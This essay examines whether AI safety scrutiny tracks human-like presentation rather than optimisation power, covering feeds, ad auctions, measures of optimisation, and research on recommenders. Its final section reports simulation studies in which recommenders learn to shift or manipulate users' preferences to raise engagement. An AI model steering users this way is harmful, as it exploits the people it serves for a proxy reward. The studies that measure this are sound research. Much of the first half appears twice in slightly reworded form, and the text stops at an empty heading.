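# Does AI safety scrutiny follow human-like presentation rather than optimisation power?

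## The claim and how it could be tested

AI safety is the effort to understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Some critics say that the people who work on it, along with journalists and lawmakers, choose their targets badly. They argue that systems that talk like people attract much more worry than software that ranks social media posts or selects advertisements, even though that software steers the behaviour of billions of people. On this view, scrutiny depends on how human a system seems rather than on its optimisation power, which is how far it can push outcomes towards those its objective ranks high, compared with what would have happened without it.

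### Feeds, ad auctions and chatbots

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react. The "For You" feed on the social network X is an ordinary example. It gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and orders the posts by those predictions. X released code for this feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *X's algorithm source code drops*, the predictions come from a transformer (the kind of neural network behind modern language models) that engineers adapted from the language model Grok-1.

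An ad-ranking system decides which advertisement each person sees. Meta holds an automatic auction when someone opens Facebook or Instagram, billions of times a day. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three inputs to the score that settles the auction: the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will engage, and the quality of the ad. Meta's developer guide *Bidding* explains that advertisers set their bids, budgets and optimisation goals. The highest bid can lose because the score also depends on the other two inputs. Suppose, leaving quality aside, that one advertiser offers $10 for a click and the system predicts a 1% chance of getting it, while a rival offers $4 with a predicted chance of 5%. The rival wins, because showing its ad is worth 20 cents on average and showing the first is worth 10.

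A chatbot lets people converse with a large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to produce language. Someone might ask ChatGPT to shorten a job application and then ask whether to take the job. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings for chatbot users, points out that chatbot developers have the same incentive as social media companies to maximise engagement, so the commercial pressure on a chatbot can be much the same as on a feed.

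The obvious difference is human-like presentation. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person self-reference as examples of human-like design. They distinguish this design from anthropomorphism, which happens in the observer and can occur without it. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move about and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Developers also don't plan every human-like feature of a chatbot. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) observe that some features emerge because the training text is full of human experience. Natural language is itself a human-like cue, they note, so even a chatbot without a name or a cheerful manner has one.

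### Who made the claim, and what they blamed

Much of the argument began on forums of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where effort does the most good. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that companies were tuning feeds for clicks and time spent, which only weakly match what users care about. They used "aligning" to mean making a recommender system serve users' values better, including what users would want if they had more information and more time to think.

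They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on such services, or about 100 million person-years every year. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full time on the problem. Vendrov expressed very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. But their main argument was that solving the problem for feeds would teach researchers how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with broad human-level abilities.

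Human-likeness plays no part in their account of the neglect. They thought that the research was too hard and risky for companies to fund heavily, and that a solution would partly be a public good. They also thought that the wider culture was well aware of the problem but that technical work was missing. Their complaint was narrower than the one people now make.

In early 2020, Lê Nguyên Hoang went further, arguing that aligning today's large-scale algorithms should be the top priority even for people mainly concerned about AGI. Hoang is a co-founder of Tournesol, a non-profit that recommends YouTube videos based on contributors' judgements. He noted that YouTube users watched a billion hours a day and that recommendations accounted for 70% of it. He reasoned that if better information could have prevented a tenth of the 140,000 measles deaths in 2018, better recommendations might have saved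 thousands of lives. A reader objected that this made the case for the work plausible but did not show that it was better than the alternatives. Hoang also complained that discussion of AI dwelt too much on futuristic robots. This comes closer to blaming human-likeness, but futuristic robots are also speculative and remote, and he did not distinguish between these features.

*Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?*, a later post to which Hoang contributed, tentatively concludes that we are. Its remark about ChatGPT is easy to misread as support for the human-likeness theory. The post argues that recommender systems widely spread enthusiasm for ChatGPT's "spectacularity", while the risks of such systems got much less notice. If that is right, ChatGPT drew attention but not much scrutiny, in the sense of attention meant to find or limit harm.

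Other writers do blame human-likeness. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, was sentient. Bloomberg's *Google Debate Over ‘Sentient’ Bots Overshadows Deeper AI Issues* (2022) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called the affair a "sideshow" and pointed to prejudice in software that screens job applicants and grades students. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI group, complained that everyone had spent the weekend discussing sentience rather than the harms AI companies do. Here a human-like system did draw attention away from impersonal ones, but the example covers only a few days of debate about consciousness, and the impersonal systems Bender mentioned were not feeds.

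Eric Drexler, who writes on alternative ways to organise machine intelligence, makes a related criticism. He accuses AI safety researchers of "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable system will be animal-like. He considers even the rational agent of economic theory anthropomorphic, because theorists invented it as an idealised human. Drexler is criticising how researchers imagine AI, and they could make the mistake he describes even when studying systems that never speak.

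Some people expect human-likeness to have the opposite effect. The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* proposes that human-like agents could make the public justifiably alarmed, because people already know that competent humans with bad intentions are dangerous. One commenter replied that some users have fallen in love with their chatbots, and that more human-like agents might make people worry less. Both predictions are speculative. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that critics of human-like language mostly assume, without testing, that it changes how people see AI.

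### The early objections

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that recommender systems were a problem in the first place. He reviewed the four items that Vendrov and Nixon had linked to as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, and a third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones and reduced cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommender systems should be blamed for that rather than, say, email. He was not convinced that feeds were harmless either.

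He therefore concluded that someone who changes a system used by billions without a specific problem to solve cannot tell whether the change will help or hurt. Suppose a company lets users describe what they want in ordinary language. People might use the feature to collect evidence that their political opponents are terrible, and polarisation would rise. Or suppose the company trains its feed on users' considered judgements but collects too few of them. The feed might then score harmful posts highly because nobody had rated anything like them. Scale makes such mistakes larger, so scale alone cannot justify intervening.

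The authors conceded the point about evidence, and in October 2021 they added a note to the post calling the evidence of concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". They stood by the rest of their argument and thought some changes, such as giving researchers access to the internals of recommender systems, were likely to do good whether or not feeds were causing any particular harm.

Shah's other objection, a conceptual one, was that alignment, as he understands it, concerns systems that act deliberately and plan in situations they have not met before, which recommender systems don't do. The authors answered that a small but growing fraction of them use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, and that these can carry out new sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah asked how they knew, as he thought most such systems were better described as repeating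 what had worked before. Another participant in the forum debate cited the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability and its goal are independent, and argued that we can therefore infer little about how capable a system is from the fact that it does a dull task like ranking videos. The reply was that an AGI could by definition do whatever a recommender system can do and more, so the case for worrying about AGI must be at least as strong.

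An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender system did not know how anyone would measure whether such a system was aligned. He said users surely preferred its suggestions to random ones, but another commenter was trying to turn off YouTube's suggestions.

I think Shah's planning criterion matters to this question. If planning is what makes a system dangerous, safety researchers have a reason to concentrate on language models that carry out tasks, regardless of how human-like those models seem.

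## The claim and how it could be tested

AI safety is the effort to understand and prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Some critics say that the people who work on it, along with journalists and lawmakers, choose their targets badly. They argue that systems that talk like a person attract much more worry than software that ranks social media posts or selects advertisements, even though that software steers the behaviour of billions of people. In their view, scrutiny depends on how human a system seems rather than on its optimisation power, which is how far it can push outcomes towards those its objective ranks high, compared with what would have happened without the system.

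### Feeds, ad auctions and chatbots

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react. For example, the "For You" feed on the social network X gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and orders the posts by those predictions. X released code for this feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report, the predictions come from a transformer that engineers adapted from the language model Grok-1. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models.

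An ad-ranking system decides which advertisement each person sees. Meta runs an automatic auction when someone opens Facebook or Instagram, billions of times a day. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* lists three inputs to the score that decides the auction: the advertiser's bid, the likelihood that the user will engage, and the quality of the ad. Meta's developer guide, *Bidding*, explains that advertisers set their bids, budgets and optimisation goals. The highest bid can lose. Suppose, leaving quality aside, that one advertiser offers $10 for a click and the system predicts a 1% chance of a click, while a rival offers $4 with a predicted chance of 5%. Showing the first ad is worth 10 cents on average and showing the second is worth 20 cents, so the rival wins.

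A chatbot lets people converse with a large language model, a program that learns to produce language from huge amounts of text. Someone might ask ChatGPT to shorten a job application and then ask whether to take the job. According to *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings for chatbot users, AI developers have an incentive to maximise engagement, like other digital platforms. A chatbot can therefore be under much the same commercial pressure as a feed.

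The obvious difference is human-like presentation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person self-reference as examples of human-like design. They distinguish this design from anthropomorphism, which happens in the observer. Anthropomorphism can occur without human-like design. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move about and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. Developers also don't plan every human-like feature of a chatbot. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, observe that some features emerge because the training text is full of human experience, and that natural language is itself a human-like cue. A chatbot therefore has at least this cue, even without a name or a cheerful manner.

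### Who made the claim, and what they blamed

Much of the argument began on forums of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where effort does the most good. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* argued that companies were tuning feeds for clicks and time spent, which only weakly match what users care about. They used "aligning" to mean making a recommender system serve users' values better, including what users would want with more information and more time to think.

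They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on such services, or about 100 million person-years every year. If better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world were working full time on the problem. Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Their main argument was instead that researchers would learn how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with broad human-level abilities, by solving the problem for feeds.

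Their explanation for the neglect doesn't involve human-likeness. They thought that the research was too hard and risky for companies to fund heavily, and that a solution would partly be a public good. They also thought that the wider culture was well aware of the problem, but that technical work on it was missing. That is a narrower complaint than the claim that the public and lawmakers scrutinise the wrong systems.

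Lê Nguyên Hoang, a co-founder of Tournesol, a non-profit that recommends YouTube videos based on contributors' judgements, argued in early 2020 that aligning today's large-scale algorithms should be the top priority even for people whose main concern is AGI. He pointed out that YouTube users watched a billion hours a day and that recommendations accounted for 70% of it. He reasoned that if better information could have prevented a tenth of the 140,000 measles deaths in 2018, better recommendations might have saved thousands of lives. A reader objected that this made the work plausible but did not show that it was better than the alternatives. Hoang also complained that discussion of AI dwelt too much on futuristic robots. This comes closer to the claim that scrutiny follows human-like presentation, but futuristic robots are also speculative and remote, and he did not separate these factors.

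Hoang contributed to a later post, *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?*, which tentatively answers yes. According to the post, enthusiasm for ChatGPT's "spectacularity" spread widely through recommender systems, while the risks of such products got much less notice. If that is right, ChatGPT drew attention without much scrutiny (attention meant to find or limit harm), so the remark doesn't support the human-likeness theory, though it is easy to misread that way.

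Other writers do blame human-likeness. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine went public with his belief that LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, was sentient. Bloomberg's *Google Debate Over ‘Sentient’ Bots Overshadows Deeper AI Issues* (2022) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called the affair a "sideshow" and pointed to prejudice in software for hiring and for grading students. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI group, complained that everyone had spent the weekend discussing sentience instead of the harm AI companies do. In this case a human-like system did draw attention away from impersonal ones. But the example covers only a few days of debate about consciousness, and the impersonal systems Bender named were not feeds.

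Eric Drexler, who writes on alternative ways to organise machine intelligence, makes a related criticism. He accuses AI safety researchers of "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal-like entity. He considers even the rational agent of economic theory anthropomorphic, since theorists invented it as an idealised human. His criticism concerns how researchers imagine AI, so it could apply even to those studying systems that never speak.

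The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues that human-like agents could make the public justifiably alarmed, because people already know how dangerous competent humans can be. One commenter replied that some users have fallen in love with their chatbots, and that more human-like agents might make people worry less. Both predictions rest on reasoning rather than experiments. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that critics of human-like language often assume, without testing it, that such language changes how people see AI.

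### The early objections

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that recommender systems were a problem in the first place, though he was not convinced they were harmless either. He went through the four pieces of evidence of harm that Vendrov and Nixon had linked to. Two were news articles, and a third seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones and reduced cognitive capacity, and he asked why anyone should blame recommender systems for that rather than, say, email.

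He concluded from this that someone who changes a system used by billions of people, without a specific problem in mind, cannot tell whether the change will help or hurt. For example, if a company lets users describe what they want in ordinary language, people might use the feature to collect evidence that their political opponents are terrible, which would increase polarisation. If the company trains its feed on users' considered judgements but collects too few of them, the feed might score harmful posts highly because nobody had rated anything like them.

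In October 2021 the authors added a note to the post conceding that the evidence of concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They maintained the rest of their argument. They thought some changes, such as opening the internals of recommender systems to researchers, would probably do good whether or not feeds were causing any particular harm.

Shah also objected that alignment, as he understands it, concerns systems that act deliberately and plan in situations they have not met before, which recommender systems don't do. The authors answered that a small but growing fraction of recommender systems use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, and that these can carry out new sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah asked how they knew this, since he thought most such systems simply repeat what worked in the past. Another participant in the forum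 debate cited the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's capability and its goal are independent, to argue that a dull task like ranking videos tells us little about how capable the system behind it is. The reply was that an AGI could by definition do whatever a recommender system can do and more, so the case for worrying about it must be at least as strong.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender system asked a simpler question, how anyone would measure whether such a system was aligned. The engineer wrote that users surely preferred its suggestions to random ones, though another commenter was trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations.

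If Shah is right that planning is what makes a system dangerous, safety researchers have a reason to concentrate on language models that carry out tasks, regardless of how those models talk.

### Three claims in one

The charge that scrutiny follows human-likeness rather than power contains three separate claims:

1. Of two equally powerful systems, the more human-like one gets more scrutiny.
2. Of two equally human-like systems, the more powerful one does not get more scrutiny.
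3. Impersonal optimisers, meaning systems that pursue an objective without presenting themselves as persons, get less scrutiny than their influence warrants.

Testing the effect of human-likeness requires pairs of systems that differ only in how human-like they seem. Hou and colleagues approximated this by describing recommender systems to some readers as "smart engines" and to others as "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use. Real products rarely come in such pairs. The claim that scrutiny does not follow optimisation power is easier to test, because it only requires comparing feeds with other feeds or chatbots with other chatbots. A law whose duties grow with the number of users would be evidence against that claim.

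It is harder to show that impersonal optimisers are neglected, because that requires a standard for how much scrutiny a given influence deserves. Shah's first objection applies fully here, since modest scrutiny may be about right if feeds do little harm. This is also the only one of the three claims that Vendrov and Nixon come close to making, and it could be true even if human-likeness had no effect on anyone.

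### Rival explanations

Comparing chatbots with feeds is not enough to test the claim, because the systems that chat are also the most generally capable. The model behind a chatbot can write code, explain chemistry and plan a holiday, while a feed orders posts. If chatbots get more scrutiny, people may be reacting to the first-person voice or to the range of things the model can do. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when another factor varies with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome.

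A simple model makes the problem exact. Let *S* be the scrutiny a system gets, *H* its human-likeness, *P* its optimisation power and *G* its general capability, and suppose that

*S* = *a* + *bH* + *cP* + *dG*.

The claim is that *b* is positive and *c* is close to zero. If an analyst leaves out *G*, the estimate of *b* will tend towards *b* + *dr*, where *r* is the amount by which general capability rises with each unit of human-likeness among systems of equal power. For example, if *b* = 0, *d* = 2 and *r* = 3, human-likeness has no effect, but each unit of it appears to add six units of scrutiny.

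Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa help to separate the effect of human-likeness on scrutiny from that of general capability. Akbulut and colleagues describe them as mostly rule-based products with realistic voices and scripted personalities, to which some users nevertheless grow attached. These assistants should have drawn a lot of scrutiny if human-likeness drives it, but little if general capability does. In the second case, a powerful coding system with no persona should also draw plenty.

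Novelty could also explain the scrutiny of chatbots. If it does, that scrutiny should fade as people get used to them, even if their design stays the same, and scrutiny of feeds should have peaked when they were new. A fair comparison would then match systems by age.

Harm may also attract more attention when it has an identifiable victim. A death that follows a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript and a grieving family, whereas a feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier leaves neither. If identifiable victims explain the scrutiny, feeds should get intense scrutiny whenever someone can link them to harm suffered by a particular child, and the diffuse harms of chatbots should get little. *Brainrot* (2026), a survey of safety priorities in generative AI, fits the second prediction. It finds that addiction and loss of skill get little attention, while cyberattacks and weapons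 of mass destruction get more and more. Because the survey covers only generative AI, a difference in human-likeness between chatbots and feeds cannot explain this gap. But a hypothetical weapon has no identifiable victim either, so the severity of the harm may matter more.

Lawmakers might write new rules for chatbots because older ones already cover platforms. If so, we should expect many chatbot bills alongside steady enforcement against feeds, and anyone who counted only laws with "AI" in the title would miss the platform rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, regulates online platforms, although a commenter on *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?* noted that the team enforcing it was short of staff.

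Finally, researchers study the systems they can access. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but proprietary and privacy concerns limit outside scrutiny of recommender systems, according to *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the ethics of these systems. Published code may not help much. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann judged X's release less transparent than it looks, because a transformer now selects the posts, whereas earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's. If access determines what researchers study, research on feeds should rise when platforms open their data and fall when they close it, and chatbots that outsiders cannot use should go largely unstudied. In 2022, outsiders could not use LaMDA. Its human-like talk was in the news for days, but, as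 Bloomberg reported, outside scientists could respond only to what Google and Lemoine chose to release.

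## How to measure a system's optimisation power

To check whether scrutiny follows optimisation power, we need a way to tell which of two systems has more of it. The best-known formal measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and a way of counting those outcomes. The number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved is divided by the total number of possible outcomes. A smaller share means more optimisation power.

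The shares are often tiny, so he converts them to bits with a logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieves. A system that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and one that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20.

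Yudkowsky offered this measure as an ideal for judging rougher methods, and did not expect anyone to calculate it exactly for most real problems. He noted that an observer may not know what a mind prefers, since even a random-looking string of coin flips could be exactly what somebody wanted. This is less of a problem for a feed, because engineers write down its objective.

### Objections and alternatives

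Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that bits measure how hard a result is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. One commenter replied that in this case the world leaves little room for improvement, and thought it an advantage that the measure separates difficulty from quality. Another noted that random guessing could be as likely to solve a subtraction problem as a notoriously hard logic problem, so a pocket calculator and a revolutionary algorithm would get the same score. This is a serious flaw in a measure of cleverness, but it matters less in a measure of influence, because a crude system can still change what a billion people do.

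*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several alternatives. The simplest keeps the logarithm but replaces counting with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. The score then depends on how likely an equally good result was anyway. To score an action with uncertain results, you average the bits over those results.

This still ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle one scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the worst and the best scores higher, averaging 0.79 bits, although it is worth only 2 on average. The post therefore tries weighting each outcome by how far it exceeds the worst one. The best of the three then scores 0.81 bits. But adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises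 that score to 1.58 bits, even though nothing in the world has changed. The post rejects the formula because it is so sensitive to the worst case.

John Wentworth showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a suitable code, which suggests measuring optimisation by the length of the description. But as the post explains, the extra bits then equal the extra units of utility. Utility has no natural unit, so anyone could double a system's measured optimisation power by doubling the utility values.

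One commenter thought that choosing the default was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a measure of optimisation power has to reflect that. For a feed, the default could be a random selection of posts, a chronological list, or life without the app, and the measured optimisation power would be very different for each.

Alex Flint's account uses no default distribution and looks instead at how a system responds to interference. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider set of starting points, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever you put it, but a set of billiard balls is not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

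Two of Flint's quantities, robustness and retargetability, help measure a system's optimisation power. Robustness is the range of disturbances the system can absorb. A barrier will stop a ball rolling into a valley, but a robot tasked with moving the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Retargetability is how easily the system can be given a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no tiny change to the valley would make the ball roll uphill.

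A related problem is how to tell whether a system has a goal at all. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a given goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such measures do not reliably distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but lacks the ability to reach it.

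### One feed, three answers

Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts and chooses the one that will engage the user most. Only one candidate in 1,000 is that good, so the choice scores −log₂(1/1,000), or about 10 bits.

We can instead score the user's total engagement over a month. Suppose that without the feed it would vary from month to month along a bell curve, and that the feed raises it by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread). Without the feed, half of all months have at least as much engagement as the median month, so the median month scores −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit even with no optimiser. The feed moves that month to 0.14 standard deviations above the median. Since 44.4% of the bell curve lies beyond that point, the score rises by 0.17 bits to −log₂(0.444), or about 1.17 bits.

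Finally, count the average engagement of a million people, each of whom varies independently of the others. Individual ups and downs mostly cancel out in such an average, so its standard deviation is only 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001 of one person's. The same shift of 0.14 is now 140 standard deviations. For a large number *z*, the chance of landing at least *z* standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve is close to

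e^(−*z*²/2) ÷ (*z*√(2π)).

With *z* = 140, the exponent is −9,800. Dividing 9,800 by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) gives 14,138 bits, and the denominator adds about 8 more, so the feed scores roughly 14,000 bits.

The same feed could produce all three scores, which differ only in the outcomes we count: single posts, one person's months, or a whole population's average. The last score also depends heavily on assuming that people are independent, which is unrealistic because they follow the same news and share each other's posts. If every pair of people had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average could not fall below 0.1, however many people there were. The shift would then be 1.4 standard deviations, and the score would drop from 14,000 bits to about 3.6.

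The score also depends on the default, meaning what the user would otherwise have seen. It is 10 bits only if the default is a random candidate. But people follow accounts they like, so a chronological list would probably do better than a random pick. If that list would have put an equally good post at the top one time in 20, the feed's choice scores only 4.3 bits.

Comparing a feed with a chatbot this way is even harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word replies, so a perfect reply could score up to 1,560 bits, much of it just for being grammatical English. That would be 156 times the score of the feed's chosen post, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more influence the reply has than the post. A fair comparison needs an outcome that both systems can affect, such as how people vote or what they buy, and the same default for both. Randomised experiments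 can measure such outcomes, with the control group as the default.

### How a ranking pipeline works

A modern feed or ad system works in stages, because running the best model on every item for every user would take too long.

In the first stage, candidate retrieval, a fast model cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist. *TransRetrieval* (2026) measures the share of items users actually interacted with that appear in such a model's top 2,000. On industrial data, this share rose from 46% for the smallest version of the model to 66% for the largest. An item left off the shortlist cannot be shown, however highly the later stages would have scored it.

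Next, a more careful model predicts how the user would react to each candidate. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for ads. The model takes in facts about the user, the ad and the context, along with a list of the user's past actions, and outputs the probability of a click and of a conversion (a purchase or another action the advertiser wants). It handles trillions of requests a day and has milliseconds for each, so it can only look at a fairly short history. A much larger model therefore runs in the background. When a user does something especially informative, usually a conversion, this model reads a longer history and compresses it into 2,048 numbers, which the fast model looks up later. The background model does more than 45 times as much computation on the user's history as the fast one.

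A feed then has to turn several predictions into a single score. LinkedIn's engineers test their model on whether users will linger on a post and whether they will contribute, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). A common method is a weighted sum. Suppose a like earns 1 point and a reply earns 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A more provocative post with chances of 5% and 3% scores 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35, so it ranks higher. If the company cuts the reply weight to 2, it changes the feed's objective without retraining any model. The scores become 0.12 and 0.11, and the first post ranks higher.

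For ads, the predictions also go into the auction, which multiplies them by the advertisers' bids. The model therefore has to estimate the probability of a click accurately, not just put the ads in the right order. If it predicts a 5% chance of a click when the true chance is 1%, the wrong advertiser can win.

Finally, users' reactions become training data for the next version of the model. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied this loop on a large short-video platform. The company wanted people to use the app less at night. For a randomly chosen group of users, it boosted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in use continued for weeks after the boost ended.

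Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more of them. In Flint's terms, the company disturbed an optimising system and gave it a better way to reach the target it already had.

### How large the models are

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by researchers at Meta, describes recommenders with 1.5 trillion parameters, already running on a platform with billions of users. Comparing this count with a leading language model's is misleading, because most of the parameters in such a system are in lookup tables that hold a list of numbers for each item. The largest encoder in that work, the part that processes a user's history,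 had about 176 million parameters.

Other industrial models are also small by the standards of language models. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports live tests of ad recommenders with 30 million to 320 million parameters. The smallest raised revenue by 2.13% and the largest by 4.43%. The developers got a similar gain without a larger model by having a mid-sized one evaluate more candidate ads before selecting.

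Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, gives a better comparison. A standard estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of training data), and the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) uses this estimate for recommenders. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. LinkedIn's engineers trained the models in their scaling tests with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations.

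Xiong and colleagues trained each version of Meta's background ad model on 30 billion examples, and two of the larger versions needed about 12 billion operations per example. Multiplying these gives a rough total of 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations for each of those two, about a thousandth of GPT-3's total. If the 12 billion covers only making the prediction, the true total is about three times higher.

Some recommenders use much more training compute. Meta's 2024 work found that model quality kept improving predictably as training compute increased, up to the amount used for GPT-3. Meta (2025) describes its ads model GEM as similar in scale to a large language model. The company trains GEM on thousands of graphics processors and uses it to improve its other ad models. Meta (2026) describes using custom code and low-precision arithmetic to get more training out of each processor.

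None of these figures measures optimisation power, because compute is an input to a system rather than an output. Xiong and colleagues' two-stage design raised conversions on Facebook's feed and Reels by 4.3%, which they value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A modest model can have an effect this large because it sits between advertisers and an enormous audience.

### Can a feed gain by changing its users?

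The pipeline above predicts users' tastes. In theory, a recommender that earns its reward over a long period could also change those tastes.

Suppose a feed will show someone ten videos. This person clicks on 30% of cooking videos, so ten of those bring in three clicks. They click on 10% of conspiracy videos at first, but on 60% after they have seen four. Ten conspiracy videos therefore bring in 0.4 clicks from the first four and 3.6 from the other six, for a total of 4. A system that maximises total clicks will show the conspiracy videos if it can discover this pattern, but a system that chooses each video for its own chance of a click will never start showing them.

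*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that even short-sighted algorithms can end up changing their users. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Ordinary training usually hides the second option, because it doesn't reward the system for the later benefits of its current actions. The researchers added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with altered versions of the best. A copy that happens to have made its users more predictable scores well and is copied in turn, although it never planned anything.

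In their simulated news service, recommenders trained this way were more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. But the researchers built the drift into the simulation by making every article that a recommender put at the top increase users' interest in its topic. They found that the outer loop speeds up this drift, but did not test whether real readers drift this way. The loop itself is fairly realistic, since a company does something similar when it keeps whichever version of its feed wins a long trial.

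Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The long-term system scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original preferences, the long-term system fell to −0.08 and the short-sighted one to 1.99. The long-term system's users were engaged with content that was worth nothing to them by their original standards. When the researchers penalised the long-term system for shifting users' preferences, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

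The users in this experiment were also simulated. They gradually adopted preferences that suited the content on offer, and they behaved more predictably with some preferences than with others, which gave the recommender an incentive to steer them towards the more predictable ones. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which the system would act on this incentive, and that real settings may differ.

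*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines user tampering. A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a system on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, with 30 recommendations for each. The system first tested left-wing users' reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles. They rarely clicked on these, but in this simulation opposing views made people more partisan, so they later clicked on left-wing articles more often. The system learned to manipulate every user except the centrist. This strategy depends on the assumption that opposing views polarise people. The researchers cite studies of social media to support the assumption,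 but call their version of it greatly simplified.

All three papers show that the incentive can exist and that some algorithms will learn to exploit it. None tested a deployed system, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition shows why measuring it is difficult. The definition compares the real system with one trained on people whose tastes no post can affect, and no platform has such people.

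The sleep campaign is evidence that a recommender can turn users' reactions into a lasting change in what they watch. But Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system discovered a taste users already had, and that the company's staff, rather than the system, caused the exploration. Discovering a taste and creating one can look the same in the data, because in both cases people watch more of something.

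### Power and danger

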